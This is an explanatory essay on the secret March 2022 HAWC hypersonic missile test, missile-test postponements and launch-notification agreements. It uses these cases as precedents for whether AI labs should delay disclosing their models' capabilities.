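# The secret HAWC missile test of March 2022 and whether AI labs should delay disclosing what their models can do

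## What a capability test tells a rival, and four ways to withhold it

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies both run capability tests, which are trials to find out what a weapon or an AI model can do. Competitors who hear of a success may build faster, spend more or prepare a defence, so whoever runs a test also has to decide whom to tell and when. In March 2022 the United States flew a prototype hypersonic missile, the Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept (HAWC), and kept the test quiet for about two weeks to avoid raising tensions with Russia during the invasion of Ukraine. AI developers have also held back news of what their models can do, or the models themselves, and the HAWC test is one precedent for judging whether such delays are wise.

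Secrecy about new weapons is a fairly recent habit. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, a study from the early Cold War, the American strategist Bernard Brodie found that nineteenth-century governments hid almost nothing about their guns and warships. The arms maker Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to its test range, and a London engineering weekly printed cross-sections of the latest guns. This openness affected what we would now call race dynamics, the way competitors' beliefs about one another change their speed and their spending on safety. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, long refused to buy experimental submarines, partly because he thought richer states such as Britain and France should pay for the experiments. When Britain built the battleship Dreadnought in secret in 1906, critics in Parliament and the press warned that secrecy at home would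 encourage secrecy abroad, and by 1914 secrecy was universal.

### Strength, timing and intent

Suppose a nuclear-armed state fires a new missile into the ocean while its rival's army is fighting in a neighbouring country. The launch is a signal, which is an action or statement from which a rival draws conclusions about strength or intentions. The rival's generals may conclude that the missile works. They may also conclude, from the date alone, that its owner is preparing to join the war. If they put their forces on alert and the first state responds in kind, the result is escalation, a step-by-step rise in a conflict's intensity or scope, intended or not. Verification means that outsiders check whether an actor's claims about its capabilities or restraint are true. Here they would check whether the missile flew as far as its owner announced and whether the launch really was a routine trial.

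A test becomes a capability demonstration when its owner shows it to others to convince them that the capability exists. Brodie distinguished demonstrations of capability from demonstrations of intention, and thought that demonstrating capability mostly avoids the political risks of demonstrating intention. He also held that disclosure has a stronger effect in tense periods than in quiet ones. Together, these observations suggest why timing causes trouble. Engineers may have set the date of a trial long before a crisis began, but the rival sees only the launch and the crisis.

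A test can affect a rival even if the tester doesn't announce it. President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion to the world, and Brodie judged that the Soviet Union lost none of the effect by leaving the announcement to him.

A signal can also be false. In the Homing Overlay tests of 1983 and 1984, American engineers fired interceptors at incoming missile warheads. Three attempts failed, and officials reported that a fourth interceptor had tracked and destroyed its target. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes the tests as part of a wider effort to mislead the Soviet Union about American progress in missile defence. The directors had planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close enough, but the early shots missed by too much for that to look plausible. For the fourth, they removed the explosive and illuminated the target, which made it easier for the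 interceptor's infrared sensors to find. The Pentagon eventually dropped the deception, partly because the American reputation for technical superiority would have suffered if the Soviets had discovered the bluff.

### How developers test an AI model

Developers can test an AI model's capabilities without a launch site. They give the model tasks, such as programming problems, exam questions or a mock computer network to break into, and score its output against known answers or with the help of graders. They often let the model use software tools and make many attempts, because a poor score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what it can do.

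A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer usually reports test results in a system card, a published account of the model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. By then the company may have been using the model in its own work for some time. Such use, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Radars and satellites can detect a missile flight, but a model's answers stay on the company's servers, so outsiders rely on the developer's word far more than a foreign air force relies on the missile tester's.

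### Four practices

"Keeping a test quiet" can mean quite different things, and the difference lies in who is left ignorant of what.

| Practice | What happens | Who does not know what |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed test | The tester puts off the trial itself, usually openly | Nobody knows the result, the tester included; the public and the rival usually know about the delay |
| Delayed announcement | The test takes place on time and the public hears of it later | For a while the public does not know that the test happened; the rival may know from its own sensors |
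| Restricted access | The developer announces the capability but gives the model only to selected users | Everyone has heard of the capability; people outside the selected group cannot try the model for themselves |
| Confidential disclosure | The tester informs a regulator, a government or a rival | The public does not know the result, and may not know that anyone else has it |

An actor can combine these four methods. A company might brief a government in confidence, announce the result a month later and then give only a few customers access. But the methods differ greatly in how well outsiders can verify them. If a state forgoes a missile test, a rival can see for itself that no missile has flown. With a delayed announcement, outsiders can check only what the tester chooses to release, and only after the event. With restricted access or confidential disclosure, some outsiders can examine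 the evidence, and everyone else has to trust that they are competent and independent.

Delaying disclosure may be worthwhile even if the news will come out anyway. Some nuclear scientists insisted that there was no secret about the atomic bomb, since the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later. Brodie answered that the timing could matter a great deal politically, and that even a short-lived secret may be worth keeping.

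### When to show and when to hide

Revealing a capability may persuade rivals who doubt a country's strength. Montgomery (2021), in *Credibility Controversies*, written just after the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, points out that states have reputations for strength as well as for resolve. The usual remedies of public pledges, private warnings and troop deployments address doubts about whether a country is willing to fight, but do little to persuade an observer who doubts that its forces would win. Montgomery argues that to do that, a government has to use its forces successfully, hold realistic exercises, run experiments with new technology or release information about secret systems, in some cases even if this means giving up an advantage in a future war.

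Disclosure does the most damage to what *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a technique for disabling missiles before launch may stop working as soon as the enemy learns which flaw it exploits. The owner can hide such a technique and deter nobody, claim to have it without proof and probably not be believed, or prove it and help the enemy find a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

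Green and Long say officials should weigh two variables: how unique the capability is, and how strongly the rival would respond. Concealment makes sense for something irreplaceable that the rival could counter cheaply. Their example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command in the early 1980s, which is known from East German intelligence sources. Disclosure makes sense where substitutes exist and the rival is slow to respond. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007, the Reagan administration revealed intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were likely to resist the expensive overhaul that would have defeated it. Green and Long's longer article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, reports that the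 history of Cold War antisubmarine warfare supports the importance of both variables. That history is a single extended case from a field where countermeasures matter more than usual.

The choice is also less stark than the article's title implies. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that a navy can disclose its ability to hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. Brodie had drawn the same distinction, writing that the most important secret about many weapons is simply that they exist, and that a rival who knows this much gains little more without blueprints, detailed photographs or actual models. A lab that restricts access to an AI model similarly announces what the model can do but withholds the model itself, although the announcement alone can be enough to set competitors to work.

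Mahnken's criteria for revealing or concealing are more detailed, and there are five:

- how much importance the rival attaches to the capability;
- how the rival's bureaucracy would respond, given its internal disputes and its limits of time and money;
- how quickly the rival could counter the capability;
- how much effort the counter would take;
- how quickly and easily the revealing state could take the next step in the competition.

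States closely guard their code-breaking and electronic warfare capabilities because rivals who learn of them can counter them quickly and easily. A capability that takes years and a lot of money to counter is a good candidate for display, especially if its owner is already developing a successor.

Mahnken is looking for ways to make a rival react, preferably by wasting money, as the Soviet Union did when it built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile against fast, high-flying American aircraft that mostly never entered service. Someone who hopes to slow a race would have to reverse his advice and withhold the result that a competitor would find most important and would spend most to answer. In AI the likely answer is imitation, since a laboratory that learns what a competing model can do will want one like it. Brodie listed the wish to avoid stimulating emulation among the purposes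 of military secrecy, and conceded that merely disclosing a weapon's existence already compromises that purpose.

Hiding a capability also has drawbacks for the side that hides it. Brodie's example is Asdic, the British device for detecting submarines. Its secrecy prevented general discussion of its limits, and the navy trusted it too much and neglected to build escort ships. Mahnken adds that a rival who is unaware of a real capability may overrate its own chances and be more willing to use force.

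### When the rival already knows

These rules mostly assume that the rival doesn't know the secret. The political scientist Austin Carson studied cases in which the rival knew it and kept it anyway.

His best-known case is the air war over Korea. Soviet pilots fought there covertly from late 1950 to the spring of 1953, and American intelligence soon noticed. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Carson's book *Secret Wars*, cites CIA reporting that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. Washington could have embarrassed Moscow by revealing this at any time, but it stayed silent, and the documents came out about half a century later.

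Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) explains the silence as tacit collusion. Both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and publicity would have made that harder. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), he compares limited war to a play. The adversary is a fellow actor who can see backstage, while the domestic public, including the hawks who would demand retaliation, sees only the front of the stage. Leaders who keep an incident backstage remain free not to retaliate. Each side can also see the other being discreet, which signals that it is trying to contain the conflict.

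Secrecy can calm a crisis even when the rival knows the secret, because the audience that matters may be the public. Winter-Levy stresses the difference between knowing something and acknowledging it, since governments keep denying operations that newspapers have already exposed, and the denials still signal some restraint.

The three reviewers in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), were largely persuaded by the theory. One of them, John Schuessler, reports that it gets both outcome and process right in 12 of the book's 16 interventions. But he suspects that moderate stakes explain much of this success, since the great powers could tolerate losing these wars, and he doubts that the pattern would hold in a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that a democratic leader who acts in secret may look passive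 to voters and, if the secret leaks, may appear to have evaded checks and balances. Carson replied that a closed-door briefing can show hawkish legislators that the president is doing more than appears. In the terms used here, such a briefing is confidential disclosure that helps maintain silence toward everyone else.

Carson limits the claim to sustained covert campaigns in wars that could plausibly spread. He told E-International Relations that secrecy in peacetime, or around isolated raids in which no other major power is involved, often has other causes. A single missile test by a country that is not fighting is a borderline case, and an AI company's unpublished result is well outside the theory's scope, so the theory applies to both by analogy at best. Carson also concedes a moral hazard, since a state that expects its rival to stay quiet may intervene more readily.

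Two governments may also be less able to keep a secret by staying silent than they were in Korea. Winter-Levy observes that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat now expose covert activity without either government's cooperation. Carson expects states to adapt by relying more on open secrets, which everyone knows about but no official confirms.

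## The HAWC hypersonic flight of March 2022

Officials delayed announcing the HAWC flight of March 2022. The missile came from a joint programme of the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Two teams, led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, built competing prototypes. The March flight was the first known success of Lockheed's version.

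### A flight of about five minutes

A hypersonic weapon flies at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) or faster. Ballistic missiles have reached such speeds for decades, but on fairly predictable paths. The newer weapons can manoeuvre at these speeds, which makes them harder to track and shoot down. In a boost-glide weapon, a rocket accelerates an unpowered vehicle, which then glides to its target. HAWC was an air-breathing cruise missile, which flies under engine power after its rocket burns out.

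The engine is a scramjet, short for supersonic combustion ramjet. It relies on its own forward speed to compress the incoming air, so it can't start from rest. A B-52 bomber released the missile off the American west coast, and a rocket booster accelerated it until the scramjet could ignite. The scramjet then burned fuel mixed with the compressed air and propelled the missile to a cruising speed above Mach 5. DARPA (2022) reported that the missile climbed above 65,000 feet and flew more than 300 nautical miles.

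A scramjet takes its oxygen from the atmosphere, so the missile can be small enough for a fighter jet to carry, according to Breaking Defense's *US hypersonic missile successful in flight test, DARPA says*. The drawback is that a scramjet missile stays in the air and has to survive the heat from friction, while a boost-glide weapon spends most of its flight in a near-vacuum. HAWC had no explosive warhead, since at hypersonic speeds the impact alone can destroy a target.

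DARPA gave no flight time, but it can be estimated from the distance and speed. Three hundred nautical miles is about 345 ordinary miles. At sea level, Mach 5 is about 3,800 miles per hour, and the missile would cover that distance in just under five and a half minutes. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at 65,000 feet, so Mach 5 there is nearer 3,300 miles per hour and the flight would take a little over six minutes. The missile exceeded Mach 5 by an undisclosed margin, which shortens the time. Liebermann's *US tested hypersonic missile in mid-March but kept it quiet*, the CNN report that broke the story, used 300 ordinary miles and gave a time of less than five minutes.

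### What officials held back

The programme itself was public, although its details were classified. The Air Force had awarded Lockheed a contract worth about $928 million in 2018, according to The War Zone's *America's Latest Hypersonic Cruise Missile Made A Secret Test Flight*. DARPA (2020) announced that both prototypes had completed captive-carry tests, in which the missile stays attached to the aircraft, and that free flights would follow within the year. DARPA (2021) also announced the first successful free flight, which the Raytheon version made in September 2021. Breaking Defense's report on that flight, *DARPA Hypersonic Cruise Missile Prototype Flies At Last*, still called HAWC a classified programme.

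For about two weeks in 2022, the public did not know that the Lockheed prototype had flown successfully, or when. Anyone who followed the programme knew that such a flight was overdue, because technical problems had held it up since late 2020. When DARPA announced the flight, it gave the altitude and distance, which it had not done after the Raytheon success. It still left out the date, the top speed and the duration, and the only picture was an artist's impression. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force immediately answered when Axios asked for the exact date while reporting *U.S. completes second hypersonic missile flight test*.

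The War Zone cautioned that there may have been other HAWC flights, successful or not, that remain classified. The way an earlier failure became public gives some reason to take this seriously. In December 2020 an attempted HAWC launch failed, and the missile apparently never left its B-52. The public learned of it from unnamed sources, who blamed "basic errors", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept (HAWC) fails to fly in 2020 as planned* (2021).

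Something similar happened with the Air-launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW), a boost-glide missile that Lockheed was also building. After a test on 13 March 2023, the Air Force waited eleven days before saying that the flight had met several of its objectives. The Japan Times (2023) reported, citing two people familiar with the results, that the missile had failed to transmit its in-flight performance data, which the Air Force had not mentioned. An outsider who relied only on official announcements would have thought both programmes were going better than they were.

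### Dating the flight

On 19 March 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry announced that its forces had fired Kinzhal missiles the day before at an underground arms depot in western Ukraine. Analysts called it the first combat use of hypersonic weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Hypersonic Missiles in Ukraine for First Time* (2022). The Kinzhal is an air-launched version of the Iskander, a short-range ballistic missile, and Liebermann noted that this technology is much less advanced than a scramjet.

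Some details of the claim were doubtful. Reuters said in a report carried by Rappler that it could not verify the claim, although Ukraine's air force confirmed that a Russian missile had struck Delyatyn, in the region Russia had named. Popular Science reported in *DARPA quietly tested a hypersonic weapon last month* that open-source investigators later compared the ministry's video with satellite images and placed the building in eastern Ukraine instead.

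American defence officials played down Russia's claim to have fired a Kinzhal hypersonic missile. On 20 March Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said he did not see it as a "game-changer", The Washington Times (2022) reported. The next day a senior defence official told reporters that he could not confirm the claim, and called it "a bit of a head-scratcher" that anyone would use such a missile on a building so close by. President Biden confirmed the claim that evening and said the weapon was almost impossible to stop (Seyler, 2022, *After Pentagon demurs, Biden confirms Russia fired hypersonic missile*). On 22 March the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, compared the Kinzhal to a sledgehammer. Biden left for Europe on 23 March to meet NATO allies.

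HAWC flew sometime during these days. Most reports put the flight in "mid-March", but that fits poorly with other details officials gave reporters. A defence official told Defense News, in a report Air Force Times carried, that the test came shortly after Russia's claim and in the same week as Biden's trip. The Hill's *US kept missile test quiet to avoid raising tensions with Russia* put it less than a week after 19 March. Liebermann's source placed it days after the Kinzhal strike, when Biden was still preparing to leave.

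If all of this is right, the missile flew between 20 March and the morning of 23 March, most likely on Monday 21 or Tuesday 22 March. Counting back two weeks from the announcement on 5 April also gives 22 March. DARPA later wrote that the flight had taken place "this past spring", which is weak evidence that it happened on or after 20 March, when spring began that year.

The exact date matters for the explanation officials gave. If the missile had flown on 15 March, for example, the silence would have lasted three weeks and begun before anyone in Washington had a Kinzhal strike to worry about.

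The test stayed secret until the morning of 5 April, when CNN (2022) reported it on air. DARPA published its release hours later.

### How unusual was two weeks?

DARPA announced four successful HAWC flights, none of them on the day of the flight. The table adds two ARRW tests for comparison. Where DARPA wrote only "early July", or journalists "early January", the lag is based on an assumed date in the first ten days of the month.

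| Flight | Announced | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| HAWC (Raytheon), September 2021 | 27 September 2021 | a week at most |
| HAWC (Lockheed), March 2022 | 5 April 2022 | two weeks |
| ARRW, 14 May 2022 | 16 May 2022 | two days |
| HAWC (Raytheon), early July 2022 | 18 July 2022 | one to two and a half weeks |
| HAWC (Lockheed), early January 2023 | 30 January 2023 | three to four weeks |
| ARRW, 13 March 2023 | 24 March 2023 | eleven days |

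The delay in announcing the March 2022 test was not unusual for a HAWC flight. DARPA (2022) took perhaps as long to announce the July flight and gave no explanation. The longest delay followed the last flight. DARPA's *Final Flight of HAWC Program Screams Through the Sky* (2023) dated it only to "this month", while The War Zone's *DARPA's Hypersonic Cruise Missile Flew Its Final Test, Follow-On To Come* dated it to early January. *Hypersonic Scramjet Missile HAWC Successfully Tested for Last Time*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that a DARPA spokesperson declined to be more precise, citing operational security.

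The war may have slowed all of DARPA's announcements, which would make the later flights a poor comparison. That leaves September 2021 as the only HAWC flight from before the invasion, and compared with that flight, officials waited about a week longer to announce the March one. But the war didn't slow every announcement. DW's *US reports successful hypersonic weapon test* (2022) says that a B-52 released an ARRW off California on a Saturday in May and the Air Force announced the success that Monday, while the fighting in Ukraine continued. Probably nobody would have noticed a delay in March if no official had told CNN that the silence was deliberate.

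### The evidence for the motive

The stated reason for the secrecy comes entirely from unnamed officials. One told Liebermann that the United States had kept quiet to avoid escalating tensions with Russia just before the president's trip. A defence official gave Defense News much the same explanation, and one confirmed it to The Hill. Rich's report for the defence publisher Janes, *USAF, DARPA complete Lockheed Martin's HAWC test flight*, cites a Pentagon official who said the purpose was to avoid provocation. These could be four different people or the same person. DARPA's release does not mention a delay, and no document has confirmed the officials' account.

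Still, the secrecy fits what the administration was doing openly. Austin had already postponed a test of the Minuteman III intercontinental missile, and the official who spoke to Defense News compared that decision to the silence about HAWC. The administration was also vague about the weapons it sent to Ukraine, and it opposed passing fighter aircraft to Ukraine through the United States because the Kremlin might see that as NATO entering the war.

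Another plausible worry is that an American success announced in the days around the flight would have looked like a reply to Russia's use of hypersonic missiles. Popular Science made this argument for the delay. General Tod Wolters, the American commander in Europe, told senators on 29 March that he thought Russia had fired the missiles to demonstrate the capability and frighten its enemy, as Bugos (2022) reported in *AUKUS to Collaborate on Hypersonics*. An announcement would also have seemed inconsistent with the Pentagon's message that week that the Kinzhal didn't matter much.

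Other facts fit this explanation less well. Biden's trip had ended by 27 March, but the test stayed secret for another nine days. By 5 April relations with Moscow had, if anything, worsened. Russian troops had withdrawn from the Kyiv region and left evidence of mass killings in Bucha, and several European governments were expelling Russian diplomats, as CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2022) reported that evening. If the aim was to wait for a calmer moment, it is hard to see why the secrecy ended that day.

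The Pentagon may not have chosen the day the test became public. DARPA may have had a press release ready, and an official may have told CNN a few hours early. Or CNN may have learned of the flight independently and forced DARPA to announce it. In that case, officials had meant to keep the test secret for longer than two weeks.

The story also made the officials who told it look good, because it showed that the Pentagon had a working scramjet missile and the restraint not to boast about it. The story conveniently appeared the same day Austin went before the House Armed Services Committee, where Representatives Mike Turner and Matt Gaetz complained that the country was behind in hypersonics. The motive officials gave is still credible, and none of this shows that they invented it, but they were interested parties. The ordinary lags in the table also mean that DARPA might have been slow to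 announce the flight anyway.

### What Russia knew, and what it said

When CNN first reported the flight, the anchor Bianna Golodryga asked whether the Russians knew about it, which is the most important question in judging whether the secrecy had any point. Barbara Starr, the network's Pentagon correspondent, answered that it was unclear whether they had any sensor that could have detected the flight.

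Nothing published since seems to settle the matter, so this is inference. The missile flew for five or six minutes off the American coast, thousands of miles from Russia. Its booster would have produced a hot exhaust plume, which early-warning satellites are built to detect, though a small air-launched rocket is a much fainter target than an intercontinental missile. The preparations might also have revealed something. Before the failed attempt of December 2020, the Air Force cleared the test area and sent up aircraft to collect data, and clearing a stretch of ocean normally means warning pilots and ships to keep out. A Russian analyst could have learned from such clues that the Americans were testing something, but it would have been much harder to learn that it was Lockheed's scramjet and that it had worked.

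The answer affects what the silence could have achieved. Officers who saw an unexplained launch during a crisis would have had to interpret it on the spot. Withholding the news for two weeks would not have helped them, and it could have made things worse, because a prompt announcement would have told them what they had seen. The Pentagon would have had to postpone the launch, as it did with the Minuteman, to prevent a misreading of the launch itself. The silence could have affected only how Moscow and the public reacted to the news. If Russian intelligence did know, both governments were keeping quiet about the same event, much like the collusion that Carson found in the Korean air war, although a single test flight is a far smaller matter to hide.

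The Russian government appears to have said nothing about the disclosure. The state news agency TASS covered it that day in a few sentences. *Pentagon confirms recent trials of US hypersonic missile* (2022) quotes DARPA's release and repeats CNN's explanation that the United States had wanted to avoid escalation, but includes no comment from any Russian official. The nearest thing to a reaction came on 28 May, two weeks after the ARRW test, and it hardly suggests alarm. Vladimir Yermakov, who ran the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, boasted to TASS that Russia was well ahead in hypersonic weapons and said that Washington was trying to repair its shaken reputation as an advanced military power.

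### Did the silence prevent anything?

The claim that silence prevented escalation cannot be strictly tested, because no one can rerun the last week of March with a prompt announcement. Russia did not escalate over HAWC while the flight was secret, and it did not visibly do so after the news came out on 5 April. The lack of a visible reaction in April weakens the case for secrecy, because the war was continuing and relations were at least as bad as before. But a defender of the decision can argue from the same facts that the two-week delay made the difference. By April the flight no longer coincided with the Kinzhal claim or the president's visit to Poland, so nobody had reason to take it for a reply.

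The closest comparisons are the successful ARRW test in May and Russia's test of the Sarmat intercontinental missile on 20 April. The Air Force announced the ARRW success within two days, and this apparently drew nothing worse than Yermakov's remarks. Russia had given notice of the Sarmat launch, and the Pentagon did not regard it as a threat, according to DW's *Russian ICBM test 'not deemed to be a threat'* (2022). Neither test took place in conditions like those of 22 March, four days after the first reported combat use of a hypersonic weapon and one day before the president flew to the region. But they show that each side could announce a missile test during this war without setting off a crisis.

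The silence had no visible effect on the arms race. The Pentagon flew HAWC on time, collected its data and flew it twice more. It used the results in follow-on programmes, including the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, for which Raytheon won the contract in September 2022. Officials were also open about American ambitions. On 5 April the United States, Britain and Australia announced that they would work together on hypersonic weapons and on defences against them. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded the next day that the partnership was intensifying the arms race. The announcement drew a sharper official response that week than the news of the successful HAWC test.

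The best argument for delaying the announcement holds even without proof that the delay worked. Even if officials saw only a tiny chance that the Kremlin would take the announcement as a threat, both sides had nuclear weapons, so that chance was worth removing when waiting did very little harm. The engineers lost nothing, since the test had already happened. Russia could not have built a defence in two weeks, and no ally was waiting for the result. The Pentagon could also end its silence at any time, but it could not have withdrawn an announcement that went down badly.

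Congress was the one group to whom the news might have mattered before it became public. On 28 March, about a week after the flight, the administration sent Congress its 2023 budget, which requested $7.2 billion for long-range weapons, including hypersonic missiles. Members considering that request had good reason to want to know that a second scramjet design had just worked. Officials may have briefed them in private, but none of the press reports mentions it. The public debate over the request went on for eight days before the test was reported.

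## Two other missile tests: one openly postponed, one hidden and exposed

In March 2022, while the Pentagon was keeping quiet about HAWC, it publicly postponed a test launch of the Minuteman III and explained why. The Minuteman III is the land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in the American nuclear arsenal, and the Air Force regularly fires an unarmed one across the Pacific to check that the fifty-year-old design still works. The previous summer, China had sent a hypersonic glide vehicle around the globe without announcing it, but a newspaper found out.

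### Two postponements in 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into "special combat readiness". The U.S. Air Force had a Minuteman test launch scheduled for that week. It plans these launches years ahead, so this one had nothing to do with Ukraine. Defense Secretary Austin postponed it on 2 March because officials feared the Kremlin would take it for a show of force, as Hennigan reported in *U.S. Postpones Long Range Missile Test Amid Nuclear Tensions With Russia* (2022). Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary, said the decision sent Putin a clear message about how seriously Washington took its nuclear responsibilities. He also said Washington wanted Moscow to reciprocate by "taking the temperature down", according to AP's *Pentagon postpones nuclear missile test launch amid rising tensions overseas*.

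The Pentagon had said it would delay the ICBM test only "a little bit". On 1 April the Air Force told Reuters that it had cancelled the launch for the same reasons as the delay (Stewart and Ali, 2022, *U.S. cancels ICBM test due to Russia nuclear tensions*). Four days later CNN revealed that HAWC had flown in the meantime.

So within one month the Pentagon postponed one missile test and carried out another. It had sensible reasons to treat them differently. A Minuteman test uses the same type of rocket that carries nuclear warheads, and early-warning satellites can easily see it. The postponed test was also one of a routine series, while engineers had been waiting for HAWC data since 2020. But a Russian officer who detected the HAWC flight might have questioned the sincerity of Kirby's statement that the United States did not intend any action that others could misunderstand.

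The second postponement came amid tensions over Taiwan. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in early August, China held large exercises and fired 11 ballistic missiles into nearby waters, according to Axios' *U.S. delays ballistic missile test amid tensions with China* (2022). On 4 August Kirby, who had moved to the National Security Council, announced that a Minuteman test planned for that week would be postponed. He said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2022) that further escalation was in nobody's interest. The Air Force flew the missile on 16 August, as Bugos (2022) reported in *Rocket for New U.S. ICBM Explodes*.

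### What a rival can read into restraint

A public postponement is itself a signal, and Russia did not have to take Kirby's word for this one. The decision also left the Air Force without its test data and drew criticism of Austin at home. A government that was only pretending to be cautious would have been less willing to accept those consequences.

The silence about HAWC could not work this way. If Russia had not detected the flight, it could not have known that Washington was holding anything back, so it could not have drawn any conclusion from the restraint. Officials in effect explained the silence to Moscow when they spoke to CNN on 5 April, after it had ended.

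Restraint can sometimes be noticed without an announcement. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, told Hennigan that Russia had shown some nuclear restraint of its own by not flying strategic bombers during its assault on Ukraine. She could notice this because such flights had been regular before the invasion. But nobody outside the programme expected a HAWC announcement in any particular week, so Moscow could not infer restraint from the lack of one.

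There is little sign that the March gesture changed Russian behaviour. American and independent analysts had seen no immediate change in Russia's nuclear forces after Putin's order, so Moscow had little to reverse. Russia also kept testing its own missiles, and flew the Sarmat ICBM on 20 April.

### The objections in Congress

Republicans in Congress attacked both postponements. Jim Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in March that Austin was sacrificing readiness for "hollow gestures", The Washington Times (2022) reported. In August Mike Rogers, his counterpart in the House, called the delay appeasement and predicted that it would invite aggression. In a letter published in *Cotton Demands Answers About Delayed Missile Test Launch* (Lovette, 2022), Senator Tom Cotton asked Austin how long Putin and Xi Jinping would be allowed to "dictate our missile-test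 schedule".

The complaint about readiness is weaker. Kirby replied in March that the delay was not a step backward in readiness and did not mean the Pentagon would cancel other routine activities. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile researcher, told Reuters that the Minuteman was extremely reliable and that missing one test was not a big deal.

Cotton's objection is harder to dismiss. If a nuclear alert stops one American launch and missile exercises stop another, a rival may conclude that threats work. A defence official answered that the test would take place "at a time of our choosing", according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon again delays nuclear missile test* (2022). Kirby said the delay would not affect deterrence, as quoted in TASS's *US ICBM test launch, delayed over Taiwan situation, to be held soon*. The launch on 16 August was a better answer than either statement, because the Air Force flew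 the missile even though China had cut off defence contacts with the United States that month. The March case supports Cotton's objection more strongly, since a short delay became a cancellation and Russia gave nothing visible in return.

Officials avoid this problem if they run the test and delay only the announcement. The Pentagon had flown the HAWC missile, so nobody could accuse it of letting Putin set the schedule.

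### Telling the rival before a launch

Governments can also privately notify a rival before a missile test so that the rival doesn't mistake it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this in May 1988, during talks on reducing strategic weapons, and decided not to wait for the larger treaty. The Soviets accepted the idea of a separate text on a Sunday, and the foreign ministers signed it that Tuesday, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988).

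The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988), whose text the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes, requires each side to notify the other at least 24 hours before it launches an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the re-entry vehicles will come down. For a launch from a submarine, the sender may name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The notice is valid for four days, and the sender doesn't have to send another if it moves the launch within those days or cancels it. Austin therefore had no duty under the agreement to tell Moscow that the Minuteman would not fly, but he announced the decision because he wanted Putin to notice it.

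The notices travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, staffed by translators and technical experts. Staff contact each other every two hours to test the line, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centers have proved their worth, but concede that it is hard to measure how much they have reduced the risk of war.

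A launch notice is a very limited form of confidential disclosure. The rival learns when and where a missile will fly, but nothing about how well it works. The START I treaty of 1991 went much further by giving each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements of speed, acceleration and engine performance that a missile transmits during a test. A rival could use these data to partly verify what the missile could do. The telemetry provisions lapsed in December 2009, and the next treaty, New START, did not renew them.

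The 1988 agreement has outlasted more ambitious arrangements. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study for the Pacific Forum by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), describes a plan from 2000 for a joint centre in Moscow where Americans and Russians would share early-warning data. The plan failed amid disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 agreement remains in force. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. In 2024 it even notified Washington before firing its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, in an attack rather than a test. Most of the compliance record is confidential, so Alberque and colleagues have to infer that both sides still comply because neither has accused the other of stopping.

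The Hague Code of Conduct, a politically but not legally binding agreement adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to more than 140 states. A subscriber is supposed to tell the others the general class of any ballistic missile or space rocket it plans to launch, along with the launch window, launch area and planned direction. Subscribers keep these notices confidential among themselves. Russia suspended its notices in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying, and the United States did not start sending its own until 2010. China, North Korea and Pakistan have never joined.

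### Why no agreement covered HAWC

The 1988 agreement applies only to long-range ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines. The Hague Code applies to ballistic missiles more generally, so whether it covers a hypersonic weapon depends on the weapon's flight path. Maitre (2024) explains in *The HCoC and New Technologies* that a glide vehicle falls within the Code if a ballistic booster carries it for a substantial part of the flight. Russia's Avangard is an example. HAWC's booster only brought the missile up to speed for its scramjet, and Maitre and Lauriane Héau state in an earlier brief that the Code does not cover scramjet-powered cruise missiles.

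The negotiators had considered cruise missiles and left them out. There was no agreed definition of a cruise missile, and most countries that had them would have refused to give notice before launching weapons they regularly use in battle. The United States, for example, fired 802 Tomahawk cruise missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Russia might still have received a hint. Under a 1972 naval agreement, Washington and Moscow issue warnings three to five days before any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. These warnings give the area and time but not the reason, so Russia would have learned little more from a HAWC warning than that something was going to happen off the American coast.

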